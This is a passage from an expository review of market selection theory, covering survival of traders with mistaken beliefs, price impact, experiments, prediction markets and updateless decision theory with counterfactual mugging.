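- If it is small, prices eventually reveal every signal and all three traders survive.
- If it is moderate, a trader who receives signals only when a better-informed rival also does can survive beside that rival. They vanish if a third trader sometimes receives a signal that nobody else has. The third trader survives, even if they receive signals much less often.
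- If it is large, prices reveal little and how often a trader is informed matters most. Traders whose information is exclusive but rare can vanish, and prices then no longer reflect what they knew.

Mailath and Sandroni caution that these results are examples and may not hold for other preferences. Blume and Easley also mention a 2005 model by Emanuela Sciubba in which informed traders pay for their information and uninformed traders do not vanish.

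### Market power

Leoni shows in *Market Power, Survival and Accuracy of Predictions in Financial Markets* that in a complete market, inaccurate predictions can drive out even a trader large enough to move prices. In the model, one large trader takes into account how their trades affect prices, while everyone else takes prices as given. If all traders are equally patient, and the others eventually predict accurately but the large trader does not, the large trader's consumption converges to zero. The proof requires some conditions on the other traders' preferences, which logarithmic utility satisfies.

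Market power does not help a large trader whose belief is wrong, because they use it to act on that belief. Suppose they are convinced that "no" will occur. They use their influence on prices to get better terms for the consumption they agree to give up if "yes" occurs, so they may give up even more of it. If "yes" keeps occurring, they have little left. Leoni notes that incomplete markets might save such a trader by making these trades impossible.

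### The case for restricting trade

If a complete market lets people lose everything on wrong beliefs, restricting trade may protect them. Blume and colleagues make this argument in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*. The usual defence of free trade is that both sides expect to gain, but their reasons may be incompatible. Blume and colleagues illustrate the problem with a plan to renovate a pedestrian street. Half the town supports it because they think it will attract crowds of tourists, and the other half because they think it won't. The vote is unanimous, although everyone can work out that half the town will be disappointed. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*.

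Blume and colleagues score a set of market rules by its worst case. For every combination of beliefs that people might hold, they calculate what each person would consume under those rules, then evaluate that consumption using each of a range of possible true probabilities. The score is the utility of the worst-off person under the least favourable combination of beliefs and true probabilities.

They apply this test to the economy in which two people share a total income of 1. Each person's probability for a given state can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. The table shows their scores as the constant consumption that would give the same utility.

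| Market | True probability is 0.5 | True probability is between 0.45 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.468 | 0.393 |
| Complete, with a transaction tax | 0.481 | 0.448 |
| Complete, with debts limited to two years' income | 0.480 | 0.471 |
| Riskless bond only | 0.497 | 0.480 |

*Consumption of the worst-off person in the worst case. If everyone knew that the true probability was 0.5, both people would consume 0.5.*

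With the wider range of possible truths, allowing only the bond is worth as much to the worst-off person as a permanent 22 per cent rise in consumption. But restrictions also limit insurance, because people use the same securities to bet and to insure against a low income. If beliefs were all between 0.49 and 0.51 and the true probability was 0.5, the complete market would score better than the bond alone. In Blume and colleagues' example, the best limit on debt is 36 per cent of an average year's income, slightly more than the 33 per cent that people with common, correct beliefs would borrow for insurance.

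These figures come from a deliberately simple economy. Its most important limitation, according to Blume and colleagues, is that restrictions cannot reduce the total amount available to consume. In a real economy, restrictions might discourage investment or the collection of information. The simulations also leave out learning, though Blume and colleagues expect limits on betting to protect people who learn slowly too.

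### Whose judgement counts

The main objection to restricting trade is that it overrides people's own judgement. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that economists should take tastes as given, and the usual welfare analysis treats a preference for one bet over another in the same way. Blume and colleagues reply that beliefs can be mistaken, and that policies to manage people's expectations would make no sense if beliefs were beyond dispute. Their reply justifies giving people better information, but preventing them from trading needs a further argument, since someone who has seen the evidence and still disagrees would refuse the protection.

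Restrictions can also harm people whose beliefs are accurate. In the simulation with the pessimist, the person who knows the true probabilities is as well off trading in a complete market as consuming a constant 0.514. If people can trade only the bond, this figure falls to 0.499. The test leaves out this loss because it counts only the worst-off person. Blume and colleagues obtain similar results with a weighted average of both people's utility, but the weights are then arbitrary.

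A regulator who doesn't know the true probabilities also can't be sure that restricting trade will help. Suppose two people have logarithmic utility and equal wealth, and one thinks a state has probability 0.6 while the other thinks 0.4. If they bet, the first consumes 0.6 in that state and 0.4 otherwise, and the second does the reverse. Forcing them to consume 0.5 each makes both better off if the true probability is between about 0.45 and 0.55. If it is 0.6, the rule makes the person with the correct belief worse off.

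In 2014, Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed a more permissive standard. It counts a trade as an improvement only if everyone involved wants it and all of them would expect to gain under at least one shared set of probabilities. A pure bet fails because no shared belief could make both sides expect to gain. Insurance can pass, even if the two sides disagree about the risk. But because the standard requires everyone's consent, a regulator can't use it to justify closing a market that traders want to keep open.

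## How long removal takes and what wrong beliefs do to prices

Even in a complete market, the survival theorems describe only what happens as time goes to infinity. A trader who is certain to vanish may keep most of their wealth for a century, and their beliefs may still affect prices after nearly all of it is gone.

### The rate of loss in years

The 0.6 trader's wealth relative to the 0.7 trader's typically halves every 32 periods, which is about a month if they bet daily and a generation if they bet once a year. Disagreements about economic growth are closer to the yearly case, because each year adds only a little evidence about average growth.

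Suppose two equally patient traders have the same constant relative risk aversion g. One knows the average growth rate of total consumption, while the other's forecast is always wrong by d. Growth has a volatility of s. Majumdar's equations imply that the log of the mistaken trader's consumption relative to the other's falls on average by

d² / (2gs²)

per year. This is the relative entropy per year, d²/(2s²), divided by risk aversion, because more cautious traders bet less on their disagreement.

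| | Volatility of 3% | Volatility of 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the log consumption ratio per year | 0.056 | 0.0035 |
| Time for the ratio to halve | 12 years | 200 years |
| Time to fall from half of total consumption to 1% | 83 years | 1,300 years |
| Chance that the mistaken trader is ahead after 100 years | 5% | 34% |

*The forecast error is one percentage point a year and risk aversion is 1. The times describe a typical path, and both traders start with equal consumption.*

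Volatility slows selection because it makes average growth harder to estimate. If growth has a volatility of 12 per cent, even a century of data gives an estimate of the average with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. The evidence against a one-point error is still weak after that century, and wealth moves only as fast as the evidence accumulates. With a risk aversion of 5, each halving takes five times as long, or about 62 and 1,000 years.

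*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* calls selection "excessively slow", based on calibrations in which some investors are wrong about average growth. That judgement depends on what people can bet on and how wrong they are. Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, puts the volatility of annual US growth since 1950 at about 2.5 per cent. With that volatility and a risk aversion of 1, a one-percentage-point error in expected growth would halve a trader's relative consumption in about 9 years. A half-point error would take about 35 years, or 170 with a risk aversion of 5.

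Bouchaud argues that an equilibrium matters only if people reach it on a realistic time scale, and that conditions may change before they do. The same objection applies to market selection, because an estimate of 200 years per halving assumes that average growth stays constant for centuries and that one investor, or a line of heirs with the same opinion, keeps making the same mistake.

### Moving prices with almost no wealth

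*The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004; final version 2006) showed that traders with little wealth can have more than a little effect on prices.

In their simplest example, a share pays a single dividend between 0 and 1, which is all there is to consume. The chance of a dividend below x is x², so low dividends are rare. If a trader with logarithmic utility owns everything, the share is worth half as much as a bond that always pays 1.

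Suppose a noise trader who wants to consume mainly when the dividend is very low now joins the market. If the dividend is below 0.001, which has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, this trader consumes 99.9 per cent of it. Otherwise the trader consumes just under 0.001. This plan costs about 0.3 per cent of all wealth, yet it lowers the share price from 0.5 bonds to about 0.25.

The share's price halves relative to the bond's because the other trader would have almost nothing to consume in the worst states and would pay a great deal for a little more. In those states, the bond pays 1 and the share pays almost nothing.

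The noise trader's plan in this example is arbitrary, but Kogan and colleagues then derive a similar plan from a wrong belief. In their main model, everyone consumes on a single final date, and the amount available grows randomly until then. A pessimist who underestimates growth buys claims that pay off if the economy does badly. If both traders have logarithmic utility, the pessimist vanishes as the final date moves further away, but the share price can stay low long after the pessimist has lost most of their wealth.

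| Year | Pessimist's share of wealth | Share price compared with a market without the pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4% |
| 50 | 5.9% | 35% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 93% |
| 150 | 0.02% | 99.7% |

*The final date is year 400, volatility is 3 per cent and the pessimist underestimates growth by one percentage point a year. Growth up to each date is at its average rate, and prices are in bonds that pay on the final date.*

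The effect is large because a one-point difference in growth changes the expected dividend about 55-fold over 400 years. In an earlier version of the paper, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2003), a pessimist underestimates growth by 13 points. By year 100, the other trader almost certainly owns nearly everything, but over a wide range of outcomes the share price is about five times as volatile as it would be without the pessimist. The period of influence is a fixed share of the total time, however distant the final date. It is about a third with this pessimist and about 15 per cent with the one in the table.

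These results also weaken De Long and colleagues' argument that noise traders can survive, which assumed that these traders do not affect prices. Kogan and colleagues reply that noise traders may affect prices even after losing nearly all their wealth, which can make it harder for them to recover.

Massari points out that nobody in these economies consumes before the final date. In Blume and Easley's economies, people consume every period, and the price of a claim on the next period converges to the surviving trader's valuation. A trader who has lost almost everything therefore mainly influences the prices of distant payments.

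### Errors that cancel

In Majumdar's model, people consume at every date and trade bonds of every maturity. As before, a dogmatic investor vanishes if their squared forecast errors add up to infinity. The price of a bond depends on the sum of the unsquared errors, positive and negative, so optimism at one time can cancel pessimism at another.

With logarithmic utility, the weight of the dogmatic investor's forecast in the price of a bond is

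q / (1 + q), where q = w × e^(−G).

Here w is the investor's current consumption relative to the rational investor's. G is the sum of the investor's errors until the bond matures, with optimistic errors counted as positive. Pessimism raises the weight because a fixed payment is worth most when the economy has done badly, and a pessimist thinks a bad economy is more likely.

Suppose a permanent pessimist underestimates growth by one percentage point a year and accounts for 1 per cent of total consumption. Their forecast gets a weight of 1.3 per cent in the price of a 30-year bond, 2.7 per cent for a 100-year bond and 60 per cent for a 500-year bond. As maturity increases, the yield converges to one percentage point below its level if only the rational investor set prices. An equally mistaken optimist's forecast gets less weight the longer the maturity.

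An investor may also swing between optimism and pessimism. In one of Majumdar's examples, the error follows a 20-year cycle and reaches 4.5 percentage points in each direction. The investor's relative consumption typically halves about every 31 years, because the squared errors accumulate. The signed errors cancel over each cycle, so the weight of the investor's forecast rises and falls with a bond's maturity. If the investor has 5 per cent of total consumption at the start of a cycle, the weight is 4.4 per cent in a 5-year bond, 5 per cent in a 10-year bond and 5.7 per cent in a 15-year bond. The weight keeps cycling at longer maturities even though the yield settles down, so one cannot infer the investor's influence from the yield on very long bonds.

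Wrong beliefs can have small effects on bond prices at the maturities people trade. In Majumdar's baseline case, a pessimist with 5 per cent of consumption at first underestimates growth by about 3.4 percentage points. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(1 + t), where t is the number of years elapsed. The pessimist raises the price of a 30-year bond by 1.8 per cent and lowers its yield by 0.06 percentage points.

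The same pessimist vanishes with probability one, but very slowly, because the sum of their squared errors grows to infinity only as fast as the logarithm of time. On a typical path, their relative consumption falls by about 8 per cent in the first 30 years and takes about 780 billion years to halve.

### New traders with old mistakes

The basic theorem assumes that the same traders live forever. In real markets people retire or die, and newcomers can bring the same mistakes back.

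Suppose that each period 2 per cent of everyone's wealth passes to newcomers, half of it to people who always forecast the true probability, 0.7, and half to people who always forecast 0.6. With logarithmic utility, selection then never eliminates the 0.6 traders. By an approximate calculation, they hold about a third of all wealth on average in the long run, which keeps the average price near 0.67. If only 0.2 per cent passes to newcomers each period, the 0.6 traders hold about 11 per cent. Prices can therefore stay wrong permanently if selection is slow compared with the rate at which wealth passes to new traders with wrong beliefs.

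Newcomers can also sustain disagreement among people who learn. Toda (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality*, re-examines a 2023 model by Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and Roger Farmer. In the model, people live for 50 years on average, and each newcomer starts with a random belief about a weekly event. Each week, everyone gives the latest event a weight of about 2 per cent and their previous belief the rest, so an initial belief loses half its influence in about eight months. Disagreement persists because new people keep arriving, but it disappears in a version where people live for ever and learn from the whole record.

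Toda corrects the model's figures for wealth inequality but accepts that disagreement can last in the model. The model cannot show whether wrong beliefs survive, because it sets the probability of the event equal to the population's average belief instead of fixing it independently of what people believe.

In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, Zhang (2026) assumes that disciplined traders profit from the mistakes of others, and that the others benefit from the liquidity disciplined traders supply. The two groups can therefore coexist in the long run. Cheaper algorithmic trading raises the share of disciplined traders in the model, but drives out the rest only if the cost advantage is large enough. Because Zhang assumes the payoffs instead of deriving them from prices, the model shows how coexistence could arise but isn't evidence that it does.

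### Luck in very large economies

Massari (2019) considers an economy with infinitely many traders, in which traders with correct beliefs can vanish even though markets are complete, total consumption is bounded and everyone is equally patient.

In Massari's leading example, an urn starts with one red and one white ball. In each period someone draws a ball and returns it together with another of the same colour. After n red balls in t draws, the probability that the next ball is red is (n + 1)/(t + 2). The uniform-prior trader uses the same formula to forecast, but here it gives the true probability. The proportion of red balls approaches a limit, which is equally likely in advance to be any value between 0 and 1.

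The skilled traders can see into the urn and always know the true probability. The unskilled traders each have a fixed forecast, and together their forecasts cover every value between 0 and 1. Each unskilled trader is almost certain to be wrong, but someone among them will have forecast from the start whatever proportion the urn settles on.

The outcome depends on risk aversion:

- If it is below 1, the unskilled group takes over and the skilled traders vanish.
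- If it is exactly 1, both groups survive.
- If it is above 1, the skilled traders take over.

The skilled traders' forecasts give every history as much probability as the unskilled traders' forecasts do on average, but the two groups save different amounts. Unskilled traders think they have found bargains, and if risk aversion is below 1, they save more in response. With utility √c, the skilled group's consumption relative to the unskilled group's falls in proportion to 1/√t, so each further tenfold fall takes about 100 times as long as the one before.

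Prices in Massari's economy still become accurate, even though the traders with correct beliefs vanish. Wealth concentrates on unskilled traders whose forecasts match the proportion in the urn. After many draws, one more ball hardly changes that proportion, so the price of a claim on the next draw converges to the value that a trader with correct beliefs would give it. In the examples of Kogan and colleagues, by contrast, mistaken traders can vanish while prices remain wrong.

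The result holds only if traders' beliefs vary widely, their risk aversion is not too high, and the true process behaves as if its long-run frequency had been drawn at random. If the true probability were 0.7 in every period, traders who knew this probability would survive.

In a finite version, 100 traders have different fixed forecasts, and another 100 are Bayesians who consider all of those forecasts equally likely. If one of the forecasts is correct and everyone has utility √c, the Bayesians survive but end up with only about 1 per cent of total consumption. With logarithmic utility they would end up with half. The basic theorem for finitely many traders still guarantees that the Bayesians survive, but in a large population their share of consumption can be very small.

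### Laboratory markets

Few studies have directly tested whether markets remove traders with wrong beliefs. A field study would have to observe traders' beliefs, total wealth and consumption for long enough to distinguish the effects of wrong beliefs from bad luck. Experimenters can control more of these factors, but only for a few hours.

Kendall and Oprea (2018), in *Are biased beliefs fit to survive?*, tested the market selection hypothesis directly. Their subjects divided wealth between consumption and two securities whose values depended on a difficult reasoning problem related to the Monty Hall puzzle. In that puzzle, a contestant chooses one of three doors, the host opens a losing door from the other two, and switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. Many people think switching and staying are equally likely to win. A trader with logarithmic utility who made this mistake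 would lose about 0.057 per round in log wealth relative to one who knew the answer, so their relative wealth would typically halve in about 12 rounds.

In Kendall and Oprea's main treatment, most subjects formed severely biased beliefs and consumed too much, while the minority with unbiased beliefs consumed close to the optimal amount. This strongly supports the market selection hypothesis in this setting, since biased subjects could in theory have survived by saving enough. Whether biased beliefs and excessive consumption go together elsewhere may depend on why people are wrong. Someone who finds the problem confusing may also plan consumption badly, but an investor with a confident and mistaken theory of growth may not.

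In *The Effect of Financial Selection in Experimental Asset Markets*, Gladyrev, Powell and Shestakova (2014) selected traders by their past earnings instead of waiting for wealth to shift between them. They ran 42 markets over seven sessions at the University of Vienna. In each market, six people traded an asset that paid a dividend of 0 or 20 cents, with equal probability, every two minutes. There were ten dividends, so the asset's expected value fell from 100 cents to zero in steps of 10.

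In each session, six people traded together in three successive markets. The experimenters then ranked them by earnings after removing the effect of lucky dividends. They put the top two, the middle two and the bottom two in separate markets, each with four newcomers. If past earnings indicated accurate beliefs, prices should have been most accurate in the markets with the top earners.

Prices were on average closest to the asset's value in the markets with middling earners and furthest from it in those with the lowest earners. The difference between the markets with middling and top earners was not statistically significant, but a regression on actual earnings showed more mispricing where the experienced traders had earned very much or very little. Traders with such extreme earnings had also been in larger bubbles before. Once Gladyrev and colleagues accounted for those bubbles, past earnings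 no longer helped explain mispricing.

A trader can earn a lot in a bubble by buying an overpriced asset and selling it for even more, so high earnings don't necessarily reflect an accurate view of the asset's value. The experiment does not test whether traders with inaccurate beliefs vanish from the market, because everyone began each market with the same endowment.

People who are wrong may also have less influence because they choose to bet less. In *Confidence, Self-Selection and Bias in the Aggregate*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2022) ran betting markets, auctions and committees with 15 standard tasks that expose errors in reasoning. They found that self-selection greatly reduced some errors in the aggregate and left others unchanged. Much of the difference depended on whether people who gave better answers were more confident. Self-selection can work in a single round, but it does not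 reduce an error that people make with full confidence.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if a stated event occurs. Researchers can follow individual accounts in the records of two large prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket. The records show who made money, but profit is an imperfect sign of accurate belief.

Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, analysed $338 million of purchases on Kalshi in the month before the 2024 US election. Accounts with more than 5,000 trades made up 79 per cent of the volume. They placed 64 per cent of their money in the main contracts on Donald Trump and had the highest returns of any group. People who traded only once placed 73 per cent of their money on Kamala Harris and had the lowest returns.

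This is only weak evidence that wealth moves to better forecasters, because Trump won and a single election reveals little about skill. After one "yes", the trader who believes the probability is 0.85 is richer than the trader who knows it is 0.7. Crane and Strumpf also report that, among accounts with more than 100 trades, most of the volume came from people who held positions on both sides of a contract, and that the prices these people paid proved fair on average.

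The evidence about influence on prices is stronger. Among accounts with more than 100 trades, which made up 93 per cent of the volume, the direction of trading was unrelated to the politics of the trader's home area. On PredictIt, an exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract, registered Democrats placed 36 per cent of their shares on Trump in 2016 and registered Republicans 58 per cent. This fits the view that limits on stakes give political preferences more influence, because they stop profit-seeking traders from betting enough to set the price. But the two exchanges and elections also differed in other ways. Such a limit also weakens selection, because traders who grow rich cannot bet beyond it.

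It takes many bets to tell skill from luck. A trader who repeatedly buys "yes" contracts at 0.65 when the true probability is 0.7 makes an average profit of 0.05 per contract, with a standard deviation of 0.46. The trader needs about 340 independent bets before the expected total profit is twice its standard deviation.

*Whether Is Not When* (2026) looks for skill on Polymarket by separating bets on whether an event will happen from bets on when. It covers 13,241 accounts that had profited or lost from timing in at least five sets of contracts with different deadlines. Of these, 7.8 per cent had timing profits significant at the 5 per cent level, compared with about 5 per cent expected from luck alone. An estimated 1.4 to 3.8 per cent have true skill in timing, and almost none appear to have skill in predicting whether events will happen.

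Timing skill partly persists. Of the accounts with significant profits on the earlier half of the contracts, 22.5 per cent also had significant profits on the later half, compared with 9 per cent of the others. But among accounts active in at least ten sets of contracts, those with significant profits mostly posted offers for others to accept, so they may have earned part of their profit by supplying liquidity. According to *Whether Is Not When*, their trades added nothing to the accuracy of current prices.

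*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) finds more persistence using a different test, which measures whether an account chose the right side of its bets more successfully than random choices would have. Of the accounts classed as skilled on one set of events, 44 per cent were also classed as skilled on another, compared with roughly 10 per cent in published studies of mutual-fund managers. But the test cannot distinguish a good statistical model from quick access to news or inside information. A basketball bettor who hears about injuries first can profit without knowing the long-run frequencies any better than their rivals.

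On Polymarket, people who buy contracts on unlikely events tend to overpay, and *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that they lose money at every level of experience. Accounts that repeatedly buy such contracts lose no more than their spending would suggest, so the losses do not come from a stable group of especially bad bettors whom the market could ruin. A salary can also protect bettors from selection, since someone who bets a small part of each month's pay can make the same mistake for decades.

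## Updateless agents in competition

In the standard model, a trader who reconsiders a plan every period still carries it out, because actions taken after one history don't affect payoffs after another. This changes if others can predict the trader's plan and reward or punish the trader for it. Some decision theorists think an agent should then keep to the plan that was best by its prior, even when it knows that another action would now give it a higher payoff. They call such an agent *updateless*.

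### Paying after tails

In Vladimir Nesov's 2009 thought experiment *Counterfactual Mugging*, an honest predictor can work out what an agent would do in any situation. The predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor will never make the offer again.

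An agent that considers only what can still happen will refuse, because it would lose $100 for nothing in return. But before the toss, a plan to pay was worth $4,950 more on average than a plan to refuse, which was worth nothing. Nesov notes that someone who knew about the deal in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if they failed to pay. The agent can't do this because it first hears of the deal after the toss.

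Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, also in 2009. An agent that follows it considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a particular answer to a particular input, wherever someone runs or predicts that procedure. It weighs the consequences by its original probabilities instead of revising them before choosing an action. Answering "pay" to the input "tails" costs $100 if the coin lands tails and earns $10,000 if it lands heads, so the agent pays without needing a contract.

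To get this result, the agent must choose a general rule instead of a single action, and, as *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) explains, it must do so without conditioning on what it has observed. If it picks the best rule given that the coin landed tails, it will choose a rule of refusing, because its calculation leaves out the heads case.

If the predictor is equally reliable about agents that pay and agents that refuse, a plan to pay is better on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.5 per cent of the time.

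An ordinary opponent can also act as the predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a game in which Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability that the card is high, and Alice loses the square of that number. If her card is low, she is tempted to show it, because she would then lose nothing. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he will conclude that a hidden card is high, so she will lose 1 whenever she has a high card, or 0.5 on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 0.5 and she loses only 0.25 each time. Hiding a low card therefore increases her loss when the card is low, but reduces it by more when the card is high.

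### Where updating stops being enough

*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, a 2010 essay by AlephNeil, explains that ordinary updating finds the best plan if the outcome depends only on the agent's own actions and chance, the agent forgets nothing, and the game ends after finitely many moves. The agent can then work backwards from the last decision. A predictor breaks the first condition, because what happens after the coin lands heads depends on what the agent would have done if it had landed tails.

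This also breaks the earlier proof that a Bayesian trader never wants to change the plan. The proof works only if a better continuation after one history improves the whole plan. Keeping the $100 is a better continuation after tails, but it makes the whole plan worse because it forfeits $10,000 after heads. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* describes such cases as ones where the payoff depends on how the agent would respond to any input, including inputs it didn't receive.

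An updateless agent makes the same choice as an otherwise identical agent that updates if neither observes anything before choosing, even if the choice can be predicted. This holds, for example, when an agent and its exact copy each choose once.

Even when there is something to observe, updateless agents and agents that update often act the same way. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) notes that responding to an observation in the usual way is often part of the best plan. One exception is blackmail by someone who threatens only those likely to give in. Giving in may be the better response once a threat arrives, but an agent that would refuse receives fewer threats.

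### The same trades in an ordinary market

In an ordinary market, with no such predictor, an updateless agent trades exactly like a Bayesian with the same prior, preferences and wealth. An example in Dai's essay shows why. An agent must forecast the colour of each ball drawn without replacement from an urn of five red and five white balls. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. If the agent compares every possible rule for turning past draws into forecasts, the best one always sets the probability of red to the proportion of red among the remaining balls. Bayes' rule gives the same forecasts, although the agent never updates.

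A trader with logarithmic utility faces the same problem, because prices enter the calculation only as terms that the trader cannot change. For example, an updateless agent with the uniform prior has to decide at the start how to invest after "yes, yes, no". Its prior gives "yes, yes, no, yes" a probability of 1/20 and "yes, yes, no, no" a probability of 1/30, so it plans to divide its investment between "yes" and "no" in the ratio 3 to 2. A trader who has the same prior but updates it after each outcome forecasts "yes" with probability 0.6 at that point and makes the same investment.

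The updateless agent therefore fares the same as the Bayesian. If it is certain that the probability is 0.6 when the true value is 0.7, it vanishes against equally patient competitors who learn, just as the 0.6 trader does.

### A repeated version with compounding

The numbers in the next example are invented. In each round the predictor tosses a new coin. After tails, it asks the agent for a sixth of its wealth. After heads, it adds a quarter of the agent's wealth, which is 1.5 times the stake, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. The predictor reads the agent's plan, so past payments make no difference. Otherwise, even an agent that updates might pay to build a reputation.

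The agent is certain that heads has probability 0.5 and has logarithmic utility. A plan to pay multiplies its wealth by 1.25 after heads and by 5/6 after tails, so the expected change in log wealth is

0.5 × ln(1.25) + 0.5 × ln(5/6) ≈ 0.020.

A sixth is the Kelly stake at these odds for someone who believes the probability of heads is 0.5. An agent that updates on each toss before deciding never pays, so it earns nothing after heads and its wealth stays the same.

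| True probability of heads | Growth per round if the agent pays | Wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +6.3% | about 440 |
| 0.5 | +2.1% | about 7.7 |
| 0.4 | −2.0% | about 0.13 |
| 0.3 | −5.9% | about 0.002 |

*Starting wealth is 1, and heads occurs in exactly its expected proportion. An agent that refuses has 1 throughout.*

The plan to pay works only if the probability of heads is above about 0.45. It also requires a much more accurate predictor than Nesov's version does, because the reward is only slightly larger than the stake. If the coin is fair and the predictor is equally accurate about payers and refusers, it must be right at least 91 per cent of the time for payers to grow faster.

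If the true probability is 0.3, the agent that is certain of 0.5 keeps paying until it has almost nothing left. An updateless agent with a uniform prior does much better, because its best plan depends on earlier tosses. It pays after tails only if its forecast from earlier rounds was above 0.45, so it pays in the first round but refuses in the second if the first toss was tails. By a rough calculation, it accepts the deal in about six rounds and typically loses about 30 per cent of its wealth.

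If the coin is fair, the agent with the wider prior will sometimes refuse to bet after a run of tails, in about 50 rounds altogether, mostly within the first few hundred. These missed bets typically leave it with about 40 per cent of the wealth of the agent that was certain of 0.5 from the start, but afterwards its wealth grows equally fast.

A learning agent of this kind still ignores the current toss when it decides whether to pay. It uses the earlier tosses because they help it forecast the next one, and the predictor's reward in each round depends only on what the agent would do in that round.

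A predictor's rewards can also outweigh an error in the market. For example, the 0.7 trader, who knows the true probability of "yes", may bet each period against a trader who puts it at 0.62, with both saving the same fraction of their wealth. The 0.62 trader loses about 0.014 per period in log relative wealth from these bets. If a predictor also makes both traders its offer, using a separate fair coin, and only the 0.62 trader would pay, that trader gains about 0.020 per period from the offer. The 0.62 trader's log relative wealth then rises by about 0.006 per period. The survival index omits this advantage because it includes only patience and accuracy.

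### A single toss

If the predictor makes its offer only once, the agent has no record from which it could learn that its prior was wrong. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the 0.5 in Nesov's calculation comes from. With his numbers, the exact figure hardly matters, because paying is the better plan on average if the probability of heads is above 1 per cent. With the smaller reward in the repeated version, an agent with logarithmic utility should pay if the probability is 0.5 but refuse if it is 0.4, and it cannot learn from a single toss which probability is right.

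The best plan can also do worse than another when all agents face the same toss. If a thousand agents share a toss that lands tails, those who pay lose a sixth of their wealth, while those who refuse lose nothing. Selection by wealth then favours refusal, even if the coin was fair and paying was the better plan. If each agent has its own toss, about half of the payers win, and payers end up about 4 per cent richer on average than refusers.

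According to LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this theory developed, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and AI, argues that most people say they would pay if such predictors were a regular part of the environment. It is reasonable to treat many tosses differently from one. With many independent tosses, an agent that plans to pay can expect to receive the reward in some of them, and can check whether the coin is fair.

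### Does a fixed prior trap the agent?

Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that agents face a trade-off between using information and keeping the benefits of a fixed plan. If the predictor uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, an agent that calculates the digit and acts on the result may lose the reward it would have received had the digit been different. But knowing the digit could be useful elsewhere. An agent that could foresee every situation could plan to use the digit in some and ignore it in others, but Soto's concern is that no agent can foresee them all.

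Yudkowsky replied in the comments that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can plan to use what it learns, but argued that it must decide in advance which actions should depend on which information, using only its prior. A bad prior can lead to a plan that ignores the evidence that would have corrected it. For this reason, and because agents with different priors may fail to coordinate, Soto expects updateless agents to perform worse on average in complex environments.

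Another commenter asked whether every prior leads to good behaviour if the agent sees enough evidence. Soto answered that this is certainly false in general. The commenter's example was an "anti-Laplacian" prior, under which an agent expects an outcome less the more often it has occurred. One such agent might forecast "yes" with probability

(number of "no" periods + 1) / (number of periods + 2).

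After 70 "yes" outcomes in 100 periods, this trader gives the next "yes" a probability of about 0.30. If the true probability is 0.7, its forecast converges to 0.3. It then loses about 0.34 per period in log wealth relative to a trader who always forecasts 0.7, four times as much as a trader who always forecasts 0.5 loses.

The example shows that some priors are hopeless, but it does not count against updatelessness in particular, because a Bayesian with the anti-Laplacian prior would make the same trades and the same losses in an ordinary market. Soto and Yudkowsky disagree about what priors very capable AI systems would have. Soto thinks some would commit early on the basis of poor priors, while Yudkowsky expects them to avoid this. Neither offers evidence that would settle the question.

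Soto also compares updateless agents to gamblers who maximise expected wealth, and agents that update to Kelly bettors, who survive longer. This comparison combines two separate choices, whether to update and how much risk to accept. In the repeated game, the updateless agent with logarithmic utility stakes a sixth of its wealth, as a Kelly bettor would. If it could choose its stake and valued only expected wealth, it would stake everything, and would have less than one chance in a thousand of having anything left after ten tosses of a fair coin. Its attitude to risk would cause that ruin. Soto acknowledges that selection might also favour updateless agents, because agents that update may lose resources to others who exploit them.

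One proposed compromise is for agents to update on the results of their own calculations but not on observations, so they would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto objects that the line between calculation and observation is unclear, and that agents that ignore it might exploit those that respect it. The commenter who suggested the compromise accepted that these agents would lose some rewards, such as the one that depends on a digit of pi, but doubted that such cases would be common.

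### Making an updateless agent learn eventually

Abram Demski accepts much of the case for updateless agents but argues in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) that they can fail to learn even with a broad prior. In Demski's main example, the predictor returns every week forever but never tosses the coin again. If the coin landed tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100 every week. If it landed heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000 every week in which the agent would have paid after tails. If the agent values money linearly, paying every week is as good a plan as paying once. After tails, the agent therefore pays $5,200 a year because the coin could have landed heads, even though it has known since the first week that the coin landed tails.

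Demski also imagines an agent whose prior gave a 50 per cent chance to finding itself in a world of lizards instead of on Earth. The lizards reward agents that would act like ordinary updaters on Earth. If the rewards are large enough, the agent refuses the predictor's offers even after finding itself on Earth, where it cannot collect them.

A commenter on Nesov's original post had made a similar point by imagining a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the first. With Nesov's numbers, an agent that will meet one of the two should plan to refuse if it thinks the chance of meeting the second is more than about a third. An updateless agent sticks to this plan even after it meets the first predictor. A prior broad enough to include the truth may also include many such strange possibilities, and an updateless agent never stops taking them into account.

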